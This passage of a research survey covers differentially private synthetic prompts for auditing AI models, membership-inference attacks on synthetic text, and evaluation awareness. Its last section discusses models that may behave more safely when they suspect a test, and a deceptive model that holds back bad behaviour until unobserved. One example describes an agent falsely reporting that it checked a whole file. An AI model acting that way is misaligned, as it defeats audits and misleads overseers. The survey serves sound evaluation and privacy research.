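This is rejection sampling in which every prompt in a cluster has the same importance weight, p_j/q_j, and m/T replaces the constant M. No cluster runs out of prompts as long as m/T is at least as large as the largest weight. To select 180,000 prompts, Yu and colleagues needed about 574,000 synthetic prompts at ε ≈ 6 and 743,000 at ε ≈ 3, which puts the largest weights at roughly 3.2 and 4.1. Both are small compared with the weights in the image experiments. An auditor could instead keep all the synthetic prompts and weight each one by p_j/q_j, because the histogram is already private.

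Using more clusters describes the mix of real prompts in more detail but leaves fewer votes in each cluster. In tests with 100 to 2,000 clusters, similarity to the real prompts rose with the number of clusters and then leveled off or fell. The votes also helped to remove bad text, because the clusters with the fewest votes had no coherent theme. The cluster with the most votes contained Python coding questions.

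Because the clusters come from synthetic prompts, the method can miss types of real prompts that the synthetic set lacks. A real prompt votes for the nearest center even if no synthetic prompt resembles it. In the earlier three-type example, real tool-use prompts might vote for the ordinary cluster, and the estimate would again miss a quarter of the failures. The histogram would not reveal the gap, because the votes would still add up to the number of real prompts. The developer could check for such gaps by publishing a noisy count of the real prompts that lie unusually far from every center. If one prompt in a thousand were that far away, the count would be about 180 in a set of this size, well above noise of 10.

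Protecting users instead of single prompts would require counting votes differently. If someone wrote 50 prompts in the same cluster, removing them would change its total by 50, and noise of 10 would not hide this. For a related voting method, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest scaling down each user's votes until the squares of their cluster totals add up to one. Someone with one prompt still casts a full vote, but someone with 100 prompts in 100 different clusters casts only a tenth of a vote in each. The histogram then gives less weight to each prompt from a frequent user, whereas a failure rate per prompt should count those prompts in full.

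Yu and colleagues measured similarity with MAUVE, a score that compares how real and synthetic texts are distributed over clusters and reaches 1 when the two match. Resampling raised it from 0.912 to 0.975 at ε ≈ 6 and from 0.893 to 0.967 at ε ≈ 3. FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, scored 0.124. Part of the improvement is expected, because resampling matches the cluster shares that this version of MAUVE compares. A version based on single words is a more independent check, and it rose less, from 0.942 to 0.961 at ε ≈ 6.

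They also trained a smaller chatbot on 180,000 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5 and asked GPT-4 to compare its responses with those of a chatbot trained on FLAN. Their chatbot won 68.9% of the comparisons when trained on real prompts without differential privacy, 62.7% when trained on synthetic prompts at ε = 5.94, and 67.8% when trained on synthetic prompts after resampling. It won only 60.7% when trained privately on the real prompts and answers themselves.

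*Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the original paper, reports much less benefit from resampling on medical abstracts with smaller generators. They trained small language models on the synthetic abstracts and measured how often these models correctly predicted the next word in real abstracts. At ε between 1 and 4, resampling changed this accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.0 percentage points. One possible reason is that the smaller generators wrote poor text within each cluster, which resampling cannot fix by changing the clusters' proportions.

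### Setting the topic mix before generation

Tan and colleagues propose CTCL, a method that sets the proportions first. Using only public data, they sorted more than six million Wikipedia pages into 1,300 topics and described each topic with ten keywords. They also trained a small language model (140 million parameters) on 430 million public documents to write a document from a short description.

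The developer then assigns each private document to its nearest topic, counts the documents per topic, and adds Gaussian noise to the counts. Next, it fine-tunes the small model under DP to write each private document from its topic's keywords. If a topic has 2% of the documents in the noisy counts, the developer uses that topic's keywords for 2% of the synthetic documents. The counts and the fine-tuning both use the private data, so the privacy budget covers both.

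The public training helped most when the privacy noise was strong. At ε = 1, a model trained on text from an ordinary private generator had a *perplexity* of 572.9 on real text (lower means better prediction). Adding keywords reduced it to 291.6, and adding the public training as well reduced it to 125.6. Without privacy noise, the figures were 63.1, 49.3 and 48.4.

Public topics are useful for an audit mainly because they don't depend on what the generator tends to write about. If real users ask about a topic that rarely appears in the synthetic set, the histogram can show it, and the developer can request more text with the right keywords. But Wikipedia topics describe subject matter, so they probably cannot separate a user who asks for an explanation of a contract from one who pressures the model to say that the contract is valid, and the model may fail much more often in the second case.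 A developer could define its own categories around such differences, as long as it either does so without looking at the private logs or counts that access against the privacy budget.

### Private Evolution

Private Evolution doesn't train a generator. Its inventors introduced it for images in 2023, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text under the name Aug-PE. The text version works as follows:

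1. The developer asks a language model for a starting set of texts, using instructions that contain no private information.
2. An embedding model turns the private records and the candidates into vectors, and each private record votes for the nearest candidate.
3. The developer adds Gaussian noise to the votes.
4. The candidates with the most votes survive.
5. The language model writes variations of the survivors, by paraphrasing them or filling in blanked-out words. The survivors and their variations become the candidates for the next round of voting.

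Only the embedding model processes the private text. The company that runs the language model sees only synthetic candidates, so a hospital could use a commercial model without sending it any records. Each round of voting uses part of the privacy budget, so more rounds require more noise in each.

The original image method sampled candidates at random in proportion to their votes. Xie and colleagues found that this produced too many repeats, so Aug-PE ranks the candidates and keeps each of the top ones once. This improves variety, but the final set reflects real frequencies less closely, because a candidate with 500 votes and one with 50 both appear once. Popular subjects may still have more surviving candidates, but not necessarily in the right proportion. To estimate a failure rate, an auditor would need to weight the candidates by their noisy votes, which the developer could publish without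 further privacy loss.

Xie and colleagues tested Aug-PE on 1.9 million Yelp reviews, 8,396 reviews of machine-learning papers and 75,316 medical abstracts. On the paper reviews at ε = 1, a classifier trained on text from Aug-PE with GPT-3.5 predicted the reviewer's recommendation correctly 43.1% of the time. Training on text from a privately fine-tuned GPT-2 Large gave 32.1%, about what a classifier gets by always choosing the most common answer. Much of this advantage came from the stronger language model. When both methods used GPT-2 Large, Aug-PE scored 32.0% on the same task, and on the medical abstracts it reached 25.1% next-word accuracy, compared with 28.9% for fine-tuning. However, Aug-PE used far less compute. Its fastest version took 27 GPU hours to produce 100,000 Yelp reviews with GPT-2 Large, while fine-tuning took about 1,770.

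In another of their experiments, the private data sometimes contributed little. On the medical abstracts, text that GPT-3.5 wrote before any voting gave a next-word accuracy of 29.7%, and all the rounds of voting, without any privacy noise, raised it only to 30.4%. On the paper reviews, voting raised accuracy at predicting a paper's research area from 34.4% to 45.4%. A good score at a low ε can therefore mean that the method preserved a lot of private information, or that the language model could already write well enough about the subject without it. An audit needs the private information, because public knowledge about medicine is little help in predicting what one hospital's staff ask a chatbot.

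Tan and colleagues later compared the methods on the medical abstracts. The table gives the next-word accuracy of the same small model after training on each kind of synthetic text. The model reached 44.3% when trained on the real abstracts without privacy protection.

| Source of the synthetic abstracts | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART-base, private fine-tuning | 30.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-2 Small, private fine-tuning | 35.0% | 26.8% |
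| Aug-PE with GPT-3.5 | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| CTCL | 35.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, private fine-tuning | 37.7% | 36.8% |

Aug-PE barely improved with a larger privacy budget. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Aug-PE produced about 2,000 abstracts and the fine-tuned generators produced 400,000. Tan and colleagues found that Aug-PE was better than CTCL when both produced only a few thousand texts, but stopped improving beyond about 10,000. A larger candidate set divides the same votes among more texts, so each text's vote count is smaller relative to the noise. This is a serious limit for rate estimates, since 10,000 prompts would contain an average of only three failures at a rate of 30 per 100,000.

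### Better starting samples

Private Evolution works poorly when the starting set is far from the private data. Paraphrasing a review of a pizzeria many times is unlikely to produce a review of a Japanese restaurant. *MAPLE* (Chien, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the language model differentially private statistics about the data at the start. A model first labels each private text according to a fixed list of attributes. AIM, an existing algorithm for tables, then creates a synthetic table of attributes under DP. For each row, the language model receives the attributes and ten similar examples from a set of 50 donated texts, and writes a new text to match. These texts become the starting set for a few rounds of Aug-PE. One tenth of the privacy budget goes to the table and the rest to the votes in those rounds.

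On 29,000 biology abstracts, MAPLE reached a MAUVE score of 0.68 at ε = 1 and 0.74 at ε = 4. Aug-PE with donated examples but no attributes reached 0.49 and 0.57. MAPLE needed two or three rounds where plain Aug-PE needed eight or nine, which cut calls to the language model by a factor of three to four.

The experiment also had a model write from aggregate information without any voting. On the biology abstracts, with no privacy noise, text written from attributes and examples alone was less similar to the real abstracts than plain Aug-PE's output. An accurate table of topics and styles evidently left out much of what makes the texts realistic.

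The donated texts came from the same collection as the private ones, which may make the method look better than it is. Chatbot users who agree to donate their conversations could differ from those who don't. Chien and colleagues expect small differences to do little harm if format, terminology and style stay the same, but they did not test this. They also report single runs, so some of the smaller differences in their results may be due to chance. MAPLE also gives up a practical advantage of Private Evolution, because the model that labels the attributes has to process the private text. A developer would have to run that model itself or trust the company that does.

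### Private prediction

Another approach shows private records directly to a language model and limits how much each record can contribute to the next word. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) split the private texts into separate batches of about 250. They show the model each text in a batch separately and ask it to write something similar. For each text, the model computes a score for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The method shifts the scores and clips the low ones so that all lie between −c and c, averages them over the batch, and draws one token at random, giving tokens with higher averages a higher probability. It then adds this token to the response for every prompt in the batch and repeats the process.

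No extra noise is necessary at the point where the model chooses a token. Models normally pick tokens at random anyway, and removing one text from the batch changes each average score by at most c divided by the batch size s, so it barely changes the probabilities. Each token still reveals a little. With a *temperature* τ, which makes the choice more random as it rises, the total cost of r tokens follows from

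$$\rho = \frac{r}{2}\left(\frac{c}{s\tau}\right)^2, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + \sqrt{4\rho\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Amin and colleagues obtained good text with s = 250, c = 10, τ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. With these settings, generating 100 tokens per batch gives ε ≈ 1.1, and generating 1,000 gives ε ≈ 3.5. Each private text belongs to only one batch, so the privacy losses of different batches do not add up. A log of 180,000 prompts would make 720 batches of 250. If a synthetic prompt has 50 tokens, the developer would get 1,440 prompts at ε ≈ 1.1 or 14,400 at ε ≈ 3.5. A privately fine-tuned generator can produce any number of prompts at a fixed ε.

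The method can reduce this privacy loss by using *public tokens*. Another copy of the model predicts the next token without seeing any private text. If its probabilities are close enough to those of the batch, the method takes the token from that copy, which adds no privacy loss. The method does add noise to this comparison. Public tokens help most with text in a rigid format. When the researchers generated movie records in JSON, a common data format, at ε = 1, public tokens increased the output from about 94 records to 893 and the share with valid syntax from 80.6% to 95.5%. Prompts for coding agents and other tools often contain similar structured text, so audits of these systems might also benefit.

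Earlier versions of private prediction produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable values of ε, whereas Amin and colleagues produced between 2,500 and 200,000, depending on the dataset and budget. A language model given 64 synthetic news articles generated at ε = 1 as examples classified 78.7% of real articles correctly, compared with 84.7% when given 64 real examples. The best private fine-tuning still gave better results for training a classifier, but with only about 1,000 private texts, private prediction produced more useful examples. This makes it a candidate for a business customer with few logs.

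Averaging over 250 texts favors what they have in common. Amin and colleagues batched texts by label, and an audit would similarly have to group prompts by topic. Otherwise, a batch that mixes recipes, tax questions and Python errors will mostly yield generic requests.

### What the experiments measured

These experiments measured how similar synthetic text was to real text or how useful it was as training data. None compared how often a model misbehaves on synthetic prompts and on real ones. The results are therefore indirect evidence of how well synthetic prompts would work in an audit, and some show that the usual scores can miss differences an audit would depend on.

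At ε = 4, BART-base wrote medical abstracts full of repeated fragments such as "NCT-2 and NCT-3", while GPT-3.5 wrote fluent ones. The two sets were almost equally useful as training data, at 30.5% and 30.3% (see table). But a chatbot is unlikely to respond to garbled prompts as it does to fluent ones. Tan and colleagues also found that greater similarity doesn't always make text more useful. CTCL's text had a higher MAUVE score than GPT-2 XL's but produced a less accurate model.

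A high similarity score is even less informative about rare failures, for the same reason as the overlap checks. Replacing every tool-use prompt in the three-type example with an ordinary question would change only 0.1% of the distribution.

Yu and colleagues removed duplicates to avoid training repeatedly on the same prompt, but this also changed the mix of prompts that their histogram measured. That matters for estimating a failure rate, which should count a request a thousand times if a thousand people send it. They also used only the users' words, without the chatbot's replies, so their prompts cannot test how a model behaves late in a conversation or after a tool returns an error. The experiments with reviews and abstracts did not involve requests to a model.

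These gaps matter less for red-teaming. Synthetic prompts that resemble real ones in subject and style can point to failures that a public test set would miss, even if some kinds of prompt are too common or too rare. Private synthetic prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.97, compared with 0.124 for FLAN, which suggests that they are a much better starting point.

Researchers could use public chat logs to directly test failure-rate estimates from synthetic prompts. They could treat part of a log as private, generate prompts from it at several values of ε, and run the same model and grader on those prompts and on held-out real ones. Comparing the failure rates within each cluster as well as overall would show whether an error comes from the wrong mix of clusters or from synthetic prompts that are easier than the real ones. The test would have to be large, because even with 100,000 prompts in each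 set and a true rate of 30 failures per 100,000, it could barely detect a synthetic set that produced only half as many failures.

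## Attacks on synthetic text and the problem of rare records

A differential privacy (DP) guarantee limits how much synthetic text can reveal, but the limit may be too loose to offer much protection, the code implementing it may contain mistakes, and much synthetic text has no guarantee. Developers can therefore attack their own synthetic data before release to see what it reveals. Most of these attacks compare records that influenced the synthetic text with similar records that did not.

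### Canaries, membership inference and reconstruction

A *canary* is an artificial record that a tester plants in the private data to see whether traces of it appear in the output. In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record and tries to work out whether it was in the private data. Membership alone can be sensitive, since being in the logs of an addiction clinic's chatbot reveals something about a person. In *reconstruction*, the attacker knows part of a record and tries to recover the rest.

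Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, studied membership inference by an attacker who sees only the synthetic text. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, on excerpts from movie reviews and on news articles, without DP. They prepared 1,000 canaries, planted about half of them with 12 copies each, and generated as many synthetic records as there were real ones. They then tried two kinds of attack:

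- The *similarity attack* finds the 25 synthetic texts most similar to a canary and averages their similarity scores.
- The *bigram attack* counts how often each word follows each other word in the synthetic text, then uses these counts to calculate how probable the canary's wording is.

A canary could score high just because it contains common phrases, so the attacker divides its score by its average score on synthetic text from four other models, two of which were trained on that canary.

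When the canaries were real movie reviews, the bigram attack separated planted from unplanted ones with an AUC of 0.74, while the similarity attacks reached about 0.60. On news articles, the bigram attack reached 0.68 and the similarity attacks at most 0.59. A search for copied sentences would have found almost nothing. In a related test, a planted 50-word canary shared an average of 4.9 four-word sequences with the synthetic reviews, compared with 4.1 for an unplanted one, and eight-word matches were very rare in both cases.

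Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, developed a stronger attack. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, on emails from the failed energy company Enron. They planted 3,000 canaries and held back another 3,000. Many of the canaries were fictional Enron emails that Gemma wrote at a high temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100,000 synthetic emails, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Gemma on them. This copy is the *attack model*, and a canary c gets the score

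$$s(c) = \log \Pr(c \mid \text{attack model}) - \log \Pr(c \mid \text{original model}).$$

A planted canary can change the synthetic emails in many small ways, even if none of the emails resembles it. Training the attack model on them combines these changes, so the model assigns the canary a slightly higher probability.

The table shows the share of planted canaries that each attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the unplanted ones. Random guessing would also identify 1% of the planted canaries.

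| Canary | Copies planted | Bigram attack | Attack model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Enron emails | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Fictional emails, temperature 0.8 | 10 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Fictional emails, temperature 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Fictional emails, temperature 0.8 | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Fictional emails, temperature 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The bigram attack did worse here than in the earlier experiment partly because Mitchell and colleagues ran it without comparison models, which they expect would strengthen both attacks. Success also depends heavily on the number of copies. With three copies, even the attack model was only slightly better than guessing, so these results are weak evidence about a prompt that one user sent once.

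To test reconstruction, Mitchell and colleagues gave the attack model the first 50 tokens of a canary and asked for the next ten. They counted how many more planted canaries than unplanted ones it completed, either exactly or with a few errors. The attack recovered a significant number of endings, although the model had trained only on synthetic emails. Reconstruction worked best on the most natural-sounding fictional emails, whereas membership inference worked best on stranger ones.

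### Testing the generator and testing the released text

If outsiders will be able to query the generator, the developer should attack the generator, using prompts chosen to bring out memorized text and, where available, the model's word probabilities. If the developer will release only a fixed set of prompts, it should attack that set instead. Access to the generator can expose much more than the synthetic text does. Meeus and colleagues found that a canary had to occur 8 to 16 times more often to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the generator.

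A good result for one released set does not cover the next, so without a DP guarantee for the generator, a developer that later samples another million prompts has to test those too. Mitchell and colleagues did not measure how leakage grows with the size of the synthetic set.

Testing the generator and testing its synthetic text also require different canaries. In Meeus and colleagues' experiments, stranger canaries were easier to detect from the generator. In the synthetic text, detection first improved with strangeness and then fell almost to chance. The generator had memorized the strangest canaries, but when prompted for a movie review, it almost never produced anything like them. On movie reviews, the most detectable canaries began with 30 words of a real review and continued with unusual text. Their AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.67 for canaries without a real opening. Many sensitive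 chatbot prompts probably also begin with a common request and continue with an unusual personal detail.

In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) look for leaks of real records rather than artificial canaries. They randomly split the private records in half, generate synthetic text from one half, and search it for details that only one record contains, such as a phone number. They call a match with the other half a *phantom disclosure*, which must be a coincidence because the generator never saw those records. When they fine-tuned a model without DP on fictional financial documents, they found 763 matches with personal information, but 271 of these came from the unused half, so counting all 763 as leaks would have greatly exaggerated the problem.

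The split also gives an estimate of ε. If the halves are equal and the generator satisfies ε-DP, the expected share of matches from the half it used is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

which is 50% at ε = 0 and 73% at ε = 1. A share well above the limit shows that the true ε must be larger. With private fine-tuning at ε = 10, the financial documents produced 15 matches from the used half and 11 from the other, which is consistent with chance.

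A result like this gives only a lower bound on leakage, because a better attack might find more. Mitchell and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma model with so little noise that its formal guarantee was practically meaningless. Their fictional emails revealed substantial memorization in that model, while older kinds of canary did not. A developer using only the older canaries could have concluded that this amount of noise was safe.

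### Why private generation loses rare failures

A model trained without DP is especially likely to memorize unusual records, because it cannot predict them from the rest of the data and has to learn their details separately. DP training limits this kind of learning. *ContinuousBench* (2026) notes that rare tokens such as names and numbers tend to produce large gradients. DP training shortens large gradients, so these details should lose more influence than common phrases. In the paper's experiments, models trained on DP synthetic text answered far fewer questions about the original documents than models trained on ordinary synthetic text, even at ε = 100. The DP text could still have a moderate MAUVE score, so its overall similarity to the originals did not show how much specific information was missing.

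Some methods deliberately exclude rare texts. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) requires synthetic texts to stay far from any infrequent private text. In one of its four collections, 90% of the texts counted as infrequent. Even without privacy noise, the synthetic set covered only 4% of that collection, although 71% of the synthetic texts were close to a real one. An auditor who checked only whether the prompts looked realistic would miss the low coverage.

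The private histogram from the previous section shows how noise can hide a rare failure. Suppose that three of 180,000 real prompts belong to a cluster on which the model fails, and the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the count. The published count might be −6 or 14, and an empty cluster could easily produce either number. An observer who had to guess whether the true count was zero or three would be right about 56% of the time. Replacing negative counts with zero also biases the counts upward, so that on average an empty cluster appears to contain four prompts and a cluster of three appears to contain 5.7.

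A cluster needs about 33 real prompts before its noisy count reliably stands out. With a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of empty clusters, the observer would detect a cluster of that size about 95% of the time. Thirty-three prompts are about 18 per 100,000 in a log of 180,000, but about 1.8 per 100,000 in a log of 1.8 million. Detection depends on the number of real prompts, not their share, so a developer with more logs can preserve rarer kinds of prompt at the same level of privacy.

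This conflict does not depend on the histogram. DP also limits what a release can reveal about a group of people, a property known as *group privacy*. Let D be the full logs and D₋ₖ the same logs without k people. Removing them one at a time changes the probability of any outcome S by at most a factor of e^ε at each step, so

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_{-k})\in S],$$

leaving δ aside. Let S be the event that an auditor examines the synthetic prompts and concludes that a certain failure occurred in the logs. Suppose the auditor would wrongly conclude this 5% of the time if nobody had met the failure. DP then limits the chance of detecting a failure that k people did meet. The table gives the highest possible value for any auditor and any method of generation.

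| People who met the failure | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 14% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 37% |
| 10 | 14% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At ε = 0.1, no auditor can learn much from the release about a failure that only two users encountered. If an auditor could, an attacker could use the same procedure to find out whether those two users were in the logs. A failure that thousands of users encountered can remain detectable because each person can contribute a little evidence. For example, noise of 10 changes a count of 2,000 by only about half a percent. The failure may still be lost if the generator writes poor prompts or merges it with something harmless.

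With a large privacy budget, the formula no longer rules out detecting the smaller group. At ε = 6, the factor for two people is about 163,000, though the noise may still hide them, as it does in the histogram. A rare failure can also appear in DP synthetic prompts because the generator learned about similar situations from public text. Such a prompt would help a red team, but it would not show that any user had encountered the failure.

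### A red-team prompt from one user's incident

Suppose a veterinary nurse on a small island asks an AI agent to check a spreadsheet of anesthetic doses before an inspection on Monday. The message names the clinic and mentions an unusual drug for an injured seal. The file stops loading at row 140 of 212, but the agent reports that it checked every row. The exchange is a valuable example for a red team, and the developer wants to share it with outside auditors.

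The developer could ask another model to paraphrase the conversation and leave out the names. A search for copied text would then find nothing, but the nurse's colleagues would still recognize the case immediately from its combination of an island, a seal, a rare drug and a Monday inspection.

Amin, Das and colleagues measured how much such rewriting reveals. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each record and told it not to reuse exact sentences or include personal information. They compared the most unusual original records with their closest rewrites, and used the similarity to distinguish records that Gemini had rewritten from held-out ones. The AUC was 0.93 for reader comments in the *New York Times* and 0.86 for tweets. The canary method of Meeus and colleagues, which looks for changes in word pairs, had an AUC of only 0.51 on the same collections. One rewritten comment still discussed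 whether FIFA would revoke titles that Colombian football clubs had won with drug money, and named the same clubs and traffickers. Even explicit identifiers sometimes remained. The rewritten LinkedIn job postings contained 121 matches with unique personal details, 116 of them from the postings that Gemini had rewritten.

Paraphrasing can also remove the cause of the failure. A cleaner version of the nurse's message might leave out a typing error or a remark that the inspector already expects a finished report. The developer can check this internally by running both versions many times. If the agent makes the false claim in 40 of 100 runs of the original and 38 of 100 runs of the paraphrase, the paraphrase probably kept the cause. If it makes the claim in only two runs of the paraphrase, the auditors would receive a much weaker test.

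A more abstract description might read: "A user asks an agent to check a long file before a deadline, and the file stops loading partway through." This removes the island, the profession, the seal and the drug, and very few people could connect it to the nurse. Auditors can use it to write hundreds of new scenarios with invoices, student records or inventory lists. But the auditors or their models make up the details of these scenarios, and the failure might depend on something the description omits, such as the number of rows already checked. If none of the new scenarios produces a failure, the auditors cannot tell whether the problem is rare or the description is too general. The description also leaves out how often the failure occurs.

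Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude, produces descriptions at a similar level. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, explains how Clio works. A model extracts the user's request from each chat and leaves out personal information. Clio then groups similar requests, filters the groups and summarizes each one. Another model rates each summary's privacy from 1 to 5. If the filter requires more than one user per group, the nurse's incident will never appear on its own.

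Even the abstract description does not satisfy DP if the developer publishes it because of this incident. The nurse's conversation may have raised the chance of publication from close to zero to close to one, which is a larger change than any reasonable ε allows. The developer could instead write a list of failure types before looking at the logs and publish a noisy count for each, but the noise would then hide a single incident. For a case this valuable, it may be better to ask the nurse for permission to share the conversation.

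### Privacy as a claim that needs evidence

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have to support any claim that a dataset is private, and that a dataset does not become private just because a model generated it. They screened papers from three major machine-learning and language conferences in 2024 and 2025. Of the ICML 2025 papers that used synthetic data, only a small minority combined statements about privacy with a formal guarantee or an attack. The screening used automated rules and did not assess whether the data were unsafe.

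They propose that anyone who presents synthetic data as private should specify the assumed attacker, state the remaining risks, and provide at least one kind of evidence. For a set of synthetic prompts, a developer might claim to protect individual users against someone who has the prompts and web access, but not to protect secrets that many employees of one company share. The evidence could be a user-level ε and the results of an attack on the released prompts.

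Zhao and colleagues also argue that synthetic data shifts privacy risk from typical people to those with unusual records. The experiments on text support this only in part. In Mitchell and colleagues' attack, moderately strange canaries leaked most and random tokens leaked least. Meeus and colleagues could barely detect their strangest canaries in the synthetic text. Real prompts about rare diseases or unusual jobs are readable text, so they probably resemble the moderately strange canaries more than the random ones. An average over all records could hide this risk, so Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for different groups. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) does this by separating outliers and rare records from a control group.

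One objection is that synthetic data is a practical way to reduce exposure, and that demanding formal evidence could stop useful sharing. Zhao and colleagues accept using synthetic data this way as long as nobody treats it as proof of privacy. A failed attack is some evidence of low risk, but how much depends on the attack. The bigram attack found almost nothing in the synthetic Enron emails, but the attack model identified a third of one set of canaries from the same emails.

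DP is a stronger answer because its bound is proven and, as Ponomareva and colleagues point out, covers attacks not yet invented. Zhao and colleagues accept a DP guarantee with a stated ε as evidence but warn that the allowance δ can matter for rare records. In principle, a procedure that published each person's complete log with probability δ could satisfy (ε, δ)-DP, and the people it exposed could be those with the most unusual records. With 100,000 users, the chance of exposing anyone this way would be at most about 10% at δ = 10⁻⁶, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the procedure could expose one person on average.

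## Whether models can tell synthetic audits from real use

Synthetic prompts can protect users' privacy and still produce a wrong failure rate if the tested model recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. It may lead the model to act more carefully than usual, and a deceptive model could hold back bad behavior until it was confident that it wasn't being tested.

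Suppose a model fails at rate r₀ when it suspects nothing and at rate r₁ when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test on a share s of the prompts, its overall failure rate is

$$r = (1-s)\,r_0 + s\,r_1.$$

A model might fail in 60 of every 100,000 conversations when it does not suspect a test (r₀) and in 10 when it does (r₁). If 5% of real conversations make it suspicious, its failure rate in deployment is 57.5 per 100,000. On a test set that it recognizes as a test 99% of the time, the rate is 10.5. Reweighting does not correct this difference.

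Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning raised the possibility of a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning raised that possibility. An obviously dangerous task could cause both suspicion and caution, so the gap does not prove that suspicion caused the caution. In one episode, a model suspected an evaluation, guessed that the evaluators probably wanted it to go ahead with a hazardous pour, and did so.

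### Measuring realism

The simplest measurement is to search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often such remarks occur in a developer's safety tests and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. This method misses cases where a model suspects a test but doesn't write that down. Evaluators can also show a model a finished transcript and ask how realistic it is. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. The ratings clustered around a few values, and the model sometimes confidently labeled real coding sessions as tests.

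They prefer a comparison, the *realism win rate*. A judge model sees one audit transcript and one real transcript and ranks them by how likely each is to come from a real user. For an audit transcript a and real transcripts d₁ to d_N,

$$W(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge ranks } a \text{ as more realistic than } d_i].$$

An audit that beats 8 of 25 real transcripts has a win rate of 32%, and the evaluator averages these rates over audits. The average would be about 50% if the audits were indistinguishable from the real transcripts, and 0% if the judge always spotted the audit. If the judge ranks consistently, the average is one minus the AUC from the earlier overlap checks, so an average win rate of 5% corresponds to an AUC of 0.95.

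The choice of judge can change the result greatly. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used each tested model as its own judge. On similar sets of audits, the win rate was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. Haiku's rate was above parity, which means that the smallest model had a wrong idea of what real use looks like. An evaluator could therefore make an audit appear realistic by choosing a weak judge.

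An audit's score also depends on which real transcripts it is compared with. Kissane and colleagues first used 25 sessions from one author's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These were mostly low-stakes tasks, so a judge could identify the audit by picking whichever transcript had more at stake. They then built a second set of 10 Claude Code sessions, 10 WildChat conversations with harmful requests, and 10 WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. When Sonnet 4.5 compared these real transcripts with one another, it ranked the harmful conversations as least realistic and the coding sessions as most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. Because a real conversation can score well below 50%, an audit's score is easier to interpret next to the score of real conversations of the same kind.

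People may miss differences that a model would detect. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators who read 64 transcripts correctly told simulated users from real ones only 51.6% of the time, and they mistook a quarter of the real sessions for AI. With so few transcripts, the true accuracy could be above 60%. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested other simulated users with a model as judge. Those played by Claude Opus 5 scored 3.92 out of 5 for similarity to human writing style, yet the judge's accuracy in telling them from real users was 42.3 percentage points away from chance.

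### Generating prompts from descriptions

Much of this research uses Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model, the *auditor*, tests another, the *target*. The auditor receives a short *seed instruction* describing a scenario, then plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tool calls.

For audits of ordinary chat, Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of real user prompts for inspiration, which made little difference. A companion study trained models to write the prompts instead:

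1. The researchers took the first user message from many WildChat conversations.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a brief description of each message.
3. They fine-tuned *base models*, which have learned to continue text but not to act as chatbots, to write the original message from its description. As an alternative, they placed many pairs of descriptions and messages in a base model's input and did not train it, which is called *many-shot prompting*.
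4. Given a new description, the generator wrote a prompt to match.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 200,000 pairs and DeepSeek V3.1 Base on 20,000, and used many-shot prompting with Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the generators on 100 held-out WildChat messages. Claude Opus 4.5 had to pick the real message from a pair containing one real and one generated message with the same description. All three generators fooled it much more often than Haiku did, even when Haiku also received many examples. The fine-tuned models followed the descriptions more closely than the many-shot model. The researchers also tried training a generator against a discriminator, as in a GAN, but training never stabilized.

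This method could be useful for restricted data because the generator learns how people write from public conversations and needs only descriptions of the private ones. A developer could take those descriptions from a differentially private table of attributes, like the one in MAPLE. Ordinary summaries of private prompts would not be safe enough, as the veterinary nurse example showed. The study did not test either arrangement.

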